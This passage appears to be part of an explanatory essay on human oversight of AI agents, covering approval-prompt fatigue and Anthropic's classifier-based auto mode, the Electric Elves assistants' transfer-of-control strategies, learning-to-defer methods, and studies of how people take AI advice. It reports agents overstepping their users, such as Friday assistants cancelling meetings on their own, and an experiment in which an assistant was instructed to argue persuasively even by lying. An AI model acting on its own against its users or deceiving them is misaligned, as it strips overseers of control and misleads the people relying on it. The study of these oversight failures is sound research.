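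The figures fit that reading, but they don't show that watching the agent works. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Danger was not among the five most common reasons. Interrupting also can't undo an email that has already been sent, although Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its models take through its programming interface are irreversible. Claude itself sorted the records into these categories, and the sessions came from a single product used overwhelmingly for software.

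The agent also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of its stops. Only 11 per cent were for approval or confirmation.

By August, Anthropic had more direct evidence that approval prompts fail. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts. The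 testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files may do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

The expected-utility rule assumes that users think before answering a question. If the user in the ordinary example approves six out of seven unwanted actions without reading, roughly the testers' rate, asking about an unwanted action is worth 0.1 instead of 0.7, because the action usually goes ahead anyway. Asking is then never the best choice, however likely it is that the user wants the action. Each needless question also makes the user answer the next one less carefully, and a rule applied to one decision at a time leaves out this effect.

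Repeated approval is poor evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an interview study of software practitioners, warns that it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work.

 

An agent that learns its user's preferences from past decisions, as LookOut did, could mistake an approval given out of tiredness for consent. Refusals can also have less effect than the user expects. One practitioner quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, saw the agent continue another way, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had set.

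### Changing the default

Anthropic chose to have its agents ask users for approval less often. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans ran in "auto mode" by default, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it rates as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

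In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had let through, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total blocked to 943. Anthropic designed this comparison and has an interest in the result, since an agent that stops less often gets more use. Still, a moderate bias would not explain so wide a gap.

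The new default also moves control from the user to the vendor. Anthropic decides what the classifier treats as dangerous, and auto mode sets aside users' own permissions if they are broad enough to allow any code to run. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, the user must leave auto mode or run the command herself. These limits probably protect most people, but a vendor that can overrule users' settings to be stricter could also do so to be laxer. Users can switch modes, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A default may not be enough where the law requires human oversight.

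People use their judgement when they are given something to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. They may reject a plan more out of taste than because it is dangerous, but the rejection still shows that they had a view. Some agents therefore ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step.

A user who approves steps one at a time can also miss that together they do something she has forbidden. Suppose she allows an agent to read her customer list and to post files to a shared folder, but forbids it to disclose customer data. If the agent posts the list to the folder, it breaks her rule using only steps she allowed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a "Cumulative Consent Ledger", which tracks where data came from and shows the user what sequence of steps the pending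 action would complete. Reviewers who used the ledger understood the situation better and decided faster than reviewers who saw the same evidence as an ordinary log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, though the study was too small to establish how large that difference is.

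## Passing a decision back and forth

A rule for acting, asking or waiting determines when a program asks its user a question, but not what it does if no answer comes while other people are waiting for the result. Research on adjustable autonomy, in which a computer's freedom to act alone can change while the system runs, addresses this problem. A transfer of control passes the right to make one particular decision from computer to human, or back. In an office where every researcher had a software assistant, a single transfer was not enough.

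### The assistants that cancelled meetings

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe the Electric Elves, a team of assistants that served their own research group at the University of Southern California. Each assistant, called Friday, tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch. It could reach the user through a window on the office computer, a handheld organiser or a mobile phone.

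Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user could generally judge this better than Friday but might not see Friday's question, and meanwhile the other participants would be waiting in the meeting room.

The first version learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked what the user wanted done and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. If the rules required it to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply, and colleagues wasted their time waiting too. The developers therefore had Friday decide for itself if the user had not replied within five minutes.

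This helped at first, but the assistants made serious mistakes once they were running around the clock. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. It also volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes ran out and it had to choose something. Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, following a rule it had learned correctly.

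The time limit had made Friday act promptly but had not given it any more information. It took over after five minutes whether a wrong choice would mean missing a sandwich or a meeting with the director. It also could not plan ahead, so it could not work out that one long postponement would annoy people less than dozens of short ones.

### Strategies instead of handovers

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of two kinds of action. One kind gives somebody control of the decision, usually with a time limit. The other changes the arrangements with the rest of the team, for example by postponing the meeting, which allows more time but has drawbacks. The sequence ends when whoever has control makes the decision.

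In their notation, H is the human, A is the agent and D is an action that buys time. H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, then lets the agent decide. H(5)DH(10)A gives the human five minutes, postpones the meeting, gives the human ten more minutes and then lets the agent decide. H alone means the agent asks and waits as long as it takes, and A alone means it never asks. The failed version of Friday used H(5)A for everything it had learned to ask about. Like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, H(5)A lets the computer act if the human doesn't respond in time.

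The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the human is likely to reply, what the delay costs the team, and what it costs to buy time. For a strategy that gives the human until time T and then lets the agent decide, the expected utility is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [q(H) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [q(A) − W(T)].

Here q(H) and q(A) are the expected values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the value lost by waiting t minutes. The function p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by time T. The integral covers cases where the human answers in time, and the last term covers cases where the agent has to take over.

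### A worked example

Suppose the human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. Replies follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, which means that a user who hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as she was in the first. Waiting t minutes costs 0.02t², so each minute of delay costs more than the one before. Then p(t) is 0.1e^(−0.1t), S(T) is e^(−0.1T), and

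EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ 0.1e^(−0.1t) × (10 − 0.02t²) dt + e^(−0.1T) × (6 − 0.02T²).

The decision itself contributes 10 if the human replies in time and 6 otherwise, which on average is

10 × (1 − e^(−0.1T)) + 6e^(−0.1T) = 10 − 4e^(−0.1T).

The average cost of waiting is 0.02 times the average square of the waiting time, which ends at the reply or at T, whichever comes first. Integration by parts turns that average square into a simpler integral:

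∫₀ᵀ 2te^(−0.1t) dt = 200 − (200 + 20T)e^(−0.1T).

Multiplying by 0.02 gives an average cost of 4 − (4 + 0.4T)e^(−0.1T). Subtracting this from the value of the decision leaves

EU(T) = 6 + 0.4Te^(−0.1T).

If the agent decides at once, T is 0 and the result is 6. If it waits indefinitely, the second term falls to 0 and the result is again 6, because the better decision adds 4 but the delay subtracts 4 on average. With a limit of 10 minutes, the result is 6 + 4/e, or about 7.47. This is the highest possible result, because the slope of the curve, 0.4(1 − 0.1T)e^(−0.1T), is zero only at T = 10.

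A quicker way to find the limit is to compare what the agent gains and loses by waiting another minute. Each further minute brings roughly a one-in-ten chance of a reply worth 4 more than the agent's own choice, so waiting gains about 0.4 a minute. After t minutes, waiting loses 0.04t a minute. The two are equal at 10 minutes, so that is the limit.

The best limit depends heavily on where the user is. Scerri and colleagues found that users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their office computer and an hour on the handheld organiser. The table uses those two averages in the example and keeps everything else the same.

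| Average time to reply | Value of waiting indefinitely | Best time limit | Value with that limit | Share of decisions the human makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9.00 | 20 minutes | 9.02 | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 6.00 | 10 minutes | 7.47 | 63% |
| 60 minutes | −134 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 6.06 | 3% |

The agent asks the user first whether or not she is at her desk, but her share of the decisions drops from nearly all to almost none when she is away. An agent that follows this calculation for the user's benefit still takes most of the effective control whenever she is slow to answer.

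The limit also depends on how highly the designer rates the agent. If the designer believes the agent's decision is worth 9 when it is worth 6, the calculated limit is only two and a half minutes. The human then makes 22 per cent of the decisions instead of 63 per cent, and the true expected value drops from 7.47 to 6.78. She would probably notice only that the agent waited less time for her.

Suppose the agent can postpone the meeting by ten minutes once the first ten have run out. The cost of waiting restarts at zero and the user is as likely to reply as before, so waiting is again worth 7.47, compared with 6 for deciding now. The cost of the first ten minutes is lost either way. Postponing is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 1.47. The same calculation applies after every further ten minutes, so an agent that assigns the same cost below 1.47 to each postponement will keep postponing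 until the user replies. The Friday agent that made almost 50 postponements was following a learned rule rather than this formula, but it also ignored the growing annoyance of everyone else. In the later version, each postponement cost more than the last, and a fourth was forbidden.

Scerri and colleagues proved some general results about when to transfer control. The agent should take a decision back only if the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement. If each minute of waiting does the same harm and reply times are exponentially distributed, this comparison doesn't change over time, so an agent that is right to hand over a decision should never take it back. Arranging more time for a reply helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply, because a user who never answers won't use the extra time and one who answers quickly doesn't need it.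 No single strategy is best in every situation. In a test on randomly generated teams, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 per cent of cases.

### Seven months with Friday

A real user moves around, so Friday cannot pick a limit when it asks and stick to it. The second version therefore used a Markov decision process, which models a situation as a set of states. Each action leads to other states with known probabilities and brings a reward or a penalty. Standard algorithms then work out a policy, which gives the best action in every state, taking into account what may happen afterwards.

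Friday had about 2,800 states for each meeting. Each state included who controlled the decision, whether the user had replied, where the user was, how long remained before the meeting, and how often it had already been postponed. Friday could ask, wait, postpone, cancel, or announce whether the user would attend. One policy was to ask the user, wait if no reply came, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user's location made a late arrival likely.

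The team used this system from June to December 2000, with ten users and nearly 700 monitored meetings. About half of most users' meetings were moved or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. The group also held seven auctions to choose a speaker for its research meeting. The software picked the speaker in five of them, and a person did in the other two. None of the earlier disasters happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly questions put to the user a few minutes too early.

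The policies agreed well with the formula. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the formula gave 14.8 for deciding without asking, 41.9 for asking and then deciding, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. Friday did ask and then decide, though it often postponed the meeting first. When the developers varied the penalty for postponing a meeting, Friday asked most often at intermediate values. It didn't need the user's opinion when the penalty was small, because a mistake hardly mattered, or when the penalty was very large, because Friday could safely rule out postponing.

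This evidence is encouraging, but the developers tested their own system on themselves and their colleagues, with no comparison group. Their model also assumed that any reply from a user would be correct. That assumption is unsafe when a user faces hundreds of questions, as the permission prompts of coding agents show. Scerri and colleagues recognised a related problem, that a user given many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them quickly, but left it for later work.

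Some users also changed their behaviour to suit the software, coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday marked them as late and postponed the meeting. Friday's predictions of when people would arrive had begun, to some extent, to determine when they came.

Users wanted a say in when Friday would ask, but few people can express their wishes as probabilities and rewards, so the developers let them forbid or require particular situations and actions. Some users forbade any rescheduling into the lunch hour. Others forbade Friday to act alone at meeting time if they were in their offices, because they knew they would always answer there. The algorithm first looked for policies that broke no prohibition, then among those for the ones that met the most requirements, and finally for the highest expected utility. Scerri and colleagues proved that it finds a policy with no chance of breaking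 a prohibition whenever such a policy exists, assuming that the model includes everything that can happen.

Such a prohibition protects the user's right to decide in a way that a high penalty for mistakes does not, because a penalty can always be outweighed if the agent is confident enough or the delay harmful enough. But an agent forbidden to act alone has to keep everybody waiting when its user doesn't respond. In practice the users asked for few prohibitions. They set ten constraints in all, which ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 states in one version of the model and left Friday to work out the rest.

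### Who sets the level of autonomy

Friday's developers let the software decide when to hand over control, within limits set by the user. The user could instead make all of these decisions herself, or she and the software could share them. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, compared these three arrangements in a simulated search for people lost in the wilderness.

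Each participant supervised 200 robot searchers and had ten minutes to find five missing people. Ten items from each missing person's backpack lay scattered nearby, along with hundreds of irrelevant objects. The searchers reported what they found, and the participant decided whether each object was a clue. Searchers could sweep a large area with wide gaps between them or comb a small area closely.

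Under agent control, the participant only sorted the objects. The searchers chose where to go, and some of them began a close search whenever the participant confirmed a clue. Under supervisor control, the participant decided how independently the searchers worked and could send them to particular areas, where they stopped and waited for orders when they had finished. Under joint control, the participant could redirect any searcher at any time, but searchers that finished a task picked their next area themselves and also reacted to confirmed clues. (Hardin and Goodrich call the three "adaptive autonomy", "adjustable autonomy" and "mixed initiative", so they use the second term more narrowly than most researchers do.)

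The first experiment, with 12 participants, varied the number of irrelevant objects. The number of missing people found did not differ significantly between the arrangements. In the second, with 18 participants, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the searchers and halved their chance of noticing anything, which made good directions more valuable. Some participants also had a map with five shaded areas where the missing people were likely to be, one of which was wrong.

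| Second experiment | Agent control | Supervisor control | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people found | Fewest | Tied for most | Tied for most |
| Estimated probability of success | Lowest | Second | Highest, about 57% |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Time the searchers stood idle | None | 18% | None |
| Average time to sort an object (simulator steps) | 163 | 923 | 550 |

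When the searchers worked on their own, they covered the most ground and found the most objects, but 88 per cent of those objects were irrelevant. People directed the search to better places, but they could not keep 200 searchers busy, and they often sent some on long journeys when others were closer. Joint control kept the searchers moving while participants were occupied elsewhere, and reduced the time participants spent managing them.

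Hardin and Goodrich conclude that joint control was best overall. It clearly beat agent control in the second experiment, but its advantage over supervisor control is less certain. The two tied on the number of people found, and the reported test of the probability of success compares all three arrangements at once, so it does not isolate the difference between these two. The result also depended on conditions that favoured human guidance, as they acknowledge when they say that the altered searchers no longer matched expert models of real ones. They suggest that joint control works when human and machine are good at different things, when the machines can make progress without waiting for instructions, and when the interface lets one person understand and direct many machines quickly.

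In this experiment, searchers without orders from the supervisor stood idle under supervisor control but made their own choices under joint control. Joint control took no decision away from her, because the searchers never overruled her. She had the right to direct every searcher in both cases, but with 200 of them she could direct only a few at a time.

### Software that learns when to defer

The formula for Friday gives the human's decision a single value, but people are better at some cases than others. In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from past cases which new ones to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proposed a training method that much of the later work builds on.

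Their system has two parts. A classifier predicts the answer, and a "rejector" decides whether the classifier or the expert should give it. To train them, the designer needs a set of past cases with the correct answer and the expert's answer to each. If all mistakes are equally serious, the best rule is to defer to the expert on a case x when

P(expert is right | x) ≥ the classifier's highest probability for any answer, given x.

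A classifier with 70 per cent confidence in its reading of an X-ray should therefore pass the image to a radiologist who is right about such images 80 per cent of the time, and keep it if she is right only 60 per cent of the time. Even at 95 per cent confidence, the classifier can defer if the radiologist is more accurate still, perhaps because she has read the patient's history, which the classifier didn't have.

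The rule is simple, but a program can't easily learn it by counting mistakes, because tiny changes in its settings usually leave the count unchanged and so don't show how to improve. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The program gives every answer a score, and the scores add up to 1. Training rewards a high score for the correct answer and, when the expert was right, a high score for "defer" as well. In the X-ray example, with an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, the ideal scores are 0.7/1.8 (about 0.39) for the most likely diagnosis and 0.8/1.8 (about 0.44) for deferring, so the program defers. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best rule.

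In one test, the program sorted small photographs into ten categories with a simulated expert whose answers followed those of real online workers. The expert alone was right 95.2 per cent of the time. Together, they were right 96.3 per cent of the time, with the program handling about half of the images and getting 99.2 per cent of those right.

Higher accuracy does not guarantee a fairer result. In another test, on detecting hateful or offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets were wrongly flagged if they were in African-American English. The gap was 0.226 for a classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert. It rose to 0.449 when the two were combined using an older method of deferring, which compares separate estimates of the classifier's and the expert's confidence. Adding a nearly even-handed expert had about doubled the bias, because the outcome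 depended on which tweets the expert received. Mozannar and Sontag's own method was not significantly fairer than the older one.

The rejector thus has a power that Friday's users and the search supervisors kept at least in part. Friday's users could insist on being asked, and a supervisor could redirect any searcher. An expert in a learning-to-defer system has full authority over the cases she receives, but in the standard design she never sees the others, so she can't correct the classifier when it is confidently wrong.

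### When the expert changes

The rejector works well only if it accurately estimates where the expert is likely to be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's method learns this from the expert's past answers and assumes that the pattern will hold. Suppose that a radiologist was right about a certain kind of image 90 per cent of the time when the system was trained, and that the classifier is right 85 per cent of the time. The system sends her those images. If she is tired and her accuracy drops to 80 per cent, the system will keep sending them, even though the classifier would now be more likely to get them right.

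Changes of this size do occur. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session for nine of the online workers whose answers Mozannar and Sontag had used. All nine had passed the attention checks.

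Recent work tries to relax the assumption. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025) handles gaps in the record of experts' answers and controls how work is distributed. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows both the available experts and their reliability to change over time. Mou and colleagues keep the original rule but replace the expert's fixed accuracy with a neural network's estimate of her current accuracy, based on her recent record. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, this consistently beat the standard method on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech.

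Fatigue also depends on the system's own choices, since each case it defers makes the expert more tired for the next. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) therefore returns to the Markov decision process and includes in its state the number of cases the expert has already handled. The simulated expert warms up and later tires. In one setting, her accuracy rises from 90 to 100 per cent and then falls towards 70. The program learns to send her the cases where she will help most, within upper and lower limits on how many she receives. With the same division of work between expert and program, it was more accurate than earlier methods, including with simulated experts not used in training.

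Tracking a real expert is harder than tracking a simulated one. Mou and colleagues' system gets feedback on the expert only from cases it sent her, and only after somebody has checked them. When the system decides a case itself, it carries forward her last recorded result. An expert who makes a few mistakes before lunch could therefore receive fewer cases afterwards and have fewer chances to show that she has recovered. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nobody recovers before the next session.

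Both groups also leave out how working with the software changes the experts. Their simulated experts get better or worse with time or workload, but none becomes less careful because she trusts the program to have handled the easy cases, and none starts to guess what the program would have answered.

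## How people take a computer's advice

Real experts, unlike simulated ones, may change their answers when they see a program's. Psychologists have a standard experiment for measuring such changes. They record a person's first judgement, give her advice, and then ask for her final judgement. They call her the "judge" and the person or computer that advises her the "adviser". The judge always keeps the right to decide, and the experiment measures how much of her answer comes from the adviser.

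### Weight on advice

In one such experiment, which Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution. The adviser supplied an estimate with a range around it. For numerical answers like these, a common measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

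weight on advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement).

Suppose our driver thinks the river road will take 50 minutes, the navigation program displays 40, and she settles on 45. She has moved five minutes across a ten-minute gap, so her weight on advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the program and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

A program's advice can determine which road a driver takes even if she gives it only half the weight in her estimate. The motorway takes 46 minutes, so she would have taken it if she had expected the river road to take 50 minutes, but she takes the river road because her estimate is now 45. If she had given the advice a weight of 0.3, her estimate would have been 47 and she would have stayed on the motorway. The program's effective control over her choice therefore depends on both the weight she gives its advice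 and how close the alternatives are.

The right weight depends on how accurate each side is. Let H be the typical size of her errors and A the typical size of the program's. If neither side tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the average squared error of a final judgement with weight w is

(1 − w)²H² + w²A²,

which is smallest when w = H² / (H² + A²). If she is typically wrong by ten minutes and the program by five, the best weight is 0.8. Her typical error is then about 4.5 minutes, which is better than either could do alone. At a weight of 0.5 it is 5.6 minutes, which beats her own ten but not the program's five. She has to move more than 60 per cent of the way before her contribution improves on the program's figure. A driver who usually ends up close to the program may therefore be using her judgement well.

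### Following too much and too little

In yes-or-no decisions, researchers can't measure how far people move toward the advice, so they count how often people follow it. That count can be misleading because it doesn't show whether people reject the right answers or the wrong ones. Suppose that a program is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that two doctors each follow it in 80. One rejects exactly the 20 wrong answers and gets every case right. The other rejects 20 answers at random, 16 of them right and 4 wrong, and gets 68 cases right. He would have got 80 right by always following the program. He over-relied on it in the 16 cases where he followed a wrong answer, and under-relied on it in the 16 where he rejected a right one.

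One form of under-reliance is widely known as algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people choosing between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. Such algorithms generally predict better, but people often chose the human, especially after watching the algorithm work. This happened even when they had watched it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

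Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, concluded instead that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They point out that people already take algorithmic advice from search engines, dating sites and film recommendation services. Yet the belief that people are averse to algorithmic advice was so widespread that companies selling it often tried hard to pass it off as human.

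People show both tendencies, and the difference may depend partly on what they want from a forecast. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, which suggests that people will take risks for exceptional accuracy and are not averse to algorithms as such. Someone who wants a nearly perfect forecast may prefer a human who is erratic but sometimes exactly right to a program that is always slightly off.

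### A small right to adjust

One way to get people to use an imperfect algorithm is to let them change its answers. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which people were rewarded for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an expert-built algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held even when the changes they could make were severely restricted.

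The right to adjust a computer's advice may not give anyone control. Suppose a program scores an applicant at 70 out of 100, and an admissions officer who would have said 50 may change the score by up to five points. The lowest she can go is 65, so the rule forces a weight on advice of at least 0.75. Her adjustment changes nothing if the college admits everyone above 60, but it decides the case if the cut-off is 68. The same right can therefore give her real control in one case and only reassurance in another, and she may feel equally in charge in both.

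Participants in the 2018 studies could also refuse the algorithm altogether, which was a more important power than adjusting it. They gave up that power in return for a small right to adjust, and they gained because the algorithm was better than they were. The same offer would work just as well for a company whose algorithm was worse than its users. Testing whether a right to adjust amounts to control would require counting how often the permitted changes alter a decision, and checking whether they do so when the user has information that the program lacks.

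### Does the human's final say improve the result?

If people knew when to follow a program and when to overrule it, the two together would do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

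They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. The combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23. The driver who gives the program a weight of 0.5 gets the same pattern. The program's figure improves her estimate, but her own guess adds enough error that the result is worse than the program's figure alone.

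When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite a set of experiments that used the same interface and the same pool of participants on different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

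Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search for the studies, select them and extract the numbers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
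| Explanations from the AI | No significant effect | Larger gain over human alone |
| Human and AI handle different parts of the task | No significant effect | Better on both comparisons |

The main pattern held with newer technology and an almost entirely new set of studies. The shortfall looks larger in 2026, but the margins of error overlap, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which the designers divided the task between human and AI in advance, too few to show much. The later evidence favours dividing work this way, with the human fully in charge of one part rather than holding a veto over the whole.

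Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The agents may also have made mistakes that the researchers missed, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The finding on explanations is especially hard to interpret, because an explanation could help people tell good advice from bad or simply make them follow a stronger program more often. Either would raise performance above that of a human alone.

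### Explanations that persuade

An experiment by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, helps to separate the two possibilities. In it, 320 people judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Each participant saw a table of facts about the individual and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation of the prediction, and the rest saw a written one that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of 20 decisions, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and learned whether they had been right.

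Marusich and colleagues preregistered three predictions. They expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. They also expected people to follow the AI more as the explanations became more persuasive. People did follow it significantly more with a neutral explanation than with none, but the increase was only marginal with mild persuasion and tapered off with extreme persuasion. Having an explanation at all therefore seems to have mattered more than how persuasive it was. Finally, they expected persuasion to weaken calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy, but found no evidence that it did.

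Explanations led people to follow a fairly accurate program more often, which should have made them more accurate. Their accuracy didn't rise, apparently because they also followed wrong predictions more often. In some groups, this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. Without an explanation, people followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. About 23 per cent of people in the persuasive groups outperformed the AI, compared with about 31 per cent in the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

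The researchers had not planned to compare right and wrong predictions, so that result needs further testing. The extreme explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off for reasons other than their persuasiveness. Participants saw the prediction before they decided anything, so nobody knows how often they would have chosen the same answer unaided. But because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the differences in reliance between groups still show an effect of the explanations.

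### An assistant that is always wrong

Marusich's participants could learn from feedback, but most people who consult an assistant receive little. Jones and colleagues ran experiments to test what difference feedback makes when an assistant is consistently wrong. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

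Hidden instructions set which answer the assistant argued for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table compares how many participants adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation after it had argued for four right answers and after four wrong ones.

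| Experiment | Confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third (420 students, half of whom had conversations) | 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference (the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be chance). With feedback, people relied on a bad assistant much less, but in the first experiment 61 per cent of them still switched, when about 40 per cent would have done so by chance. The only people who switched at a rate Jones and colleagues could not distinguish from chance were those who felt nearly certain and had seen the assistant fail four times.

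In the first two experiments, the assistant's final answer was right for about half the participants, so agreeing with it was not always a mistake. In the third experiment, the assistant was always wrong, and every participant had started with the right answer.

The conversations also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment, average confidence on the final question rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent. Someone that confident is unlikely to look for a second opinion. Recognising a bad adviser did not reliably protect people either. Those whose assistant had been wrong four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most took its advice. They also could not tell whether it had made honest mistakes or had been told to mislead them, which matters if the adviser has interests of its own.

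Earlier experiments had found that people could judge an adviser's quality without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people did this by trusting advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works as long as they are usually right themselves. Jones and colleagues removed that clue by choosing questions so that each participant had been wrong on half of the first four, and by making the assistant agree with them on half. People who ask about subjects they know well may therefore judge an assistant better than these students did, but people often consult one because they don't know the answer.

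In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Nobody told them which, but 94 per cent of those advised by the model guessed correctly. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83 per cent of the time and with the human adviser's 65 per cent. The model's persuasiveness also depended more on its record. In the final conversation, it persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had always been right before and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51 and 45 per cent.

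These results suggest how people can show both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. People trusted the model a great deal at first, then trusted it less when they saw mistakes. They trusted human advisers less from the start and hardly adjusted that trust. Human advisers may have gained little from a good record because they often couldn't explain the answers they had to defend.

The conditions favoured persuasion more than ordinary use does. The researchers chose questions on which people did no better than chance, paid nothing for correct answers, and told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible even if it had to lie. Five short conversations also cannot show what happens over months. The high rates show how far people can follow a bad assistant, but they are weak evidence of how often people do so in ordinary use.

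### Questions without a right answer

Over-reliance is easy to define when somebody knows the correct answer. But people often ask for advice about what they ought to do, and such advice can't be marked right or wrong in the same way. In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) had people respond to moral dilemmas, receive advice, and then decide again. Some dilemmas involved sacrificing one person to save others, and some came from everyday life. People were much less likely to keep their first choice when the advice opposed it, and AI advice had about the same effect as human advice. They were more likely to change their minds if they found the advice helpful.

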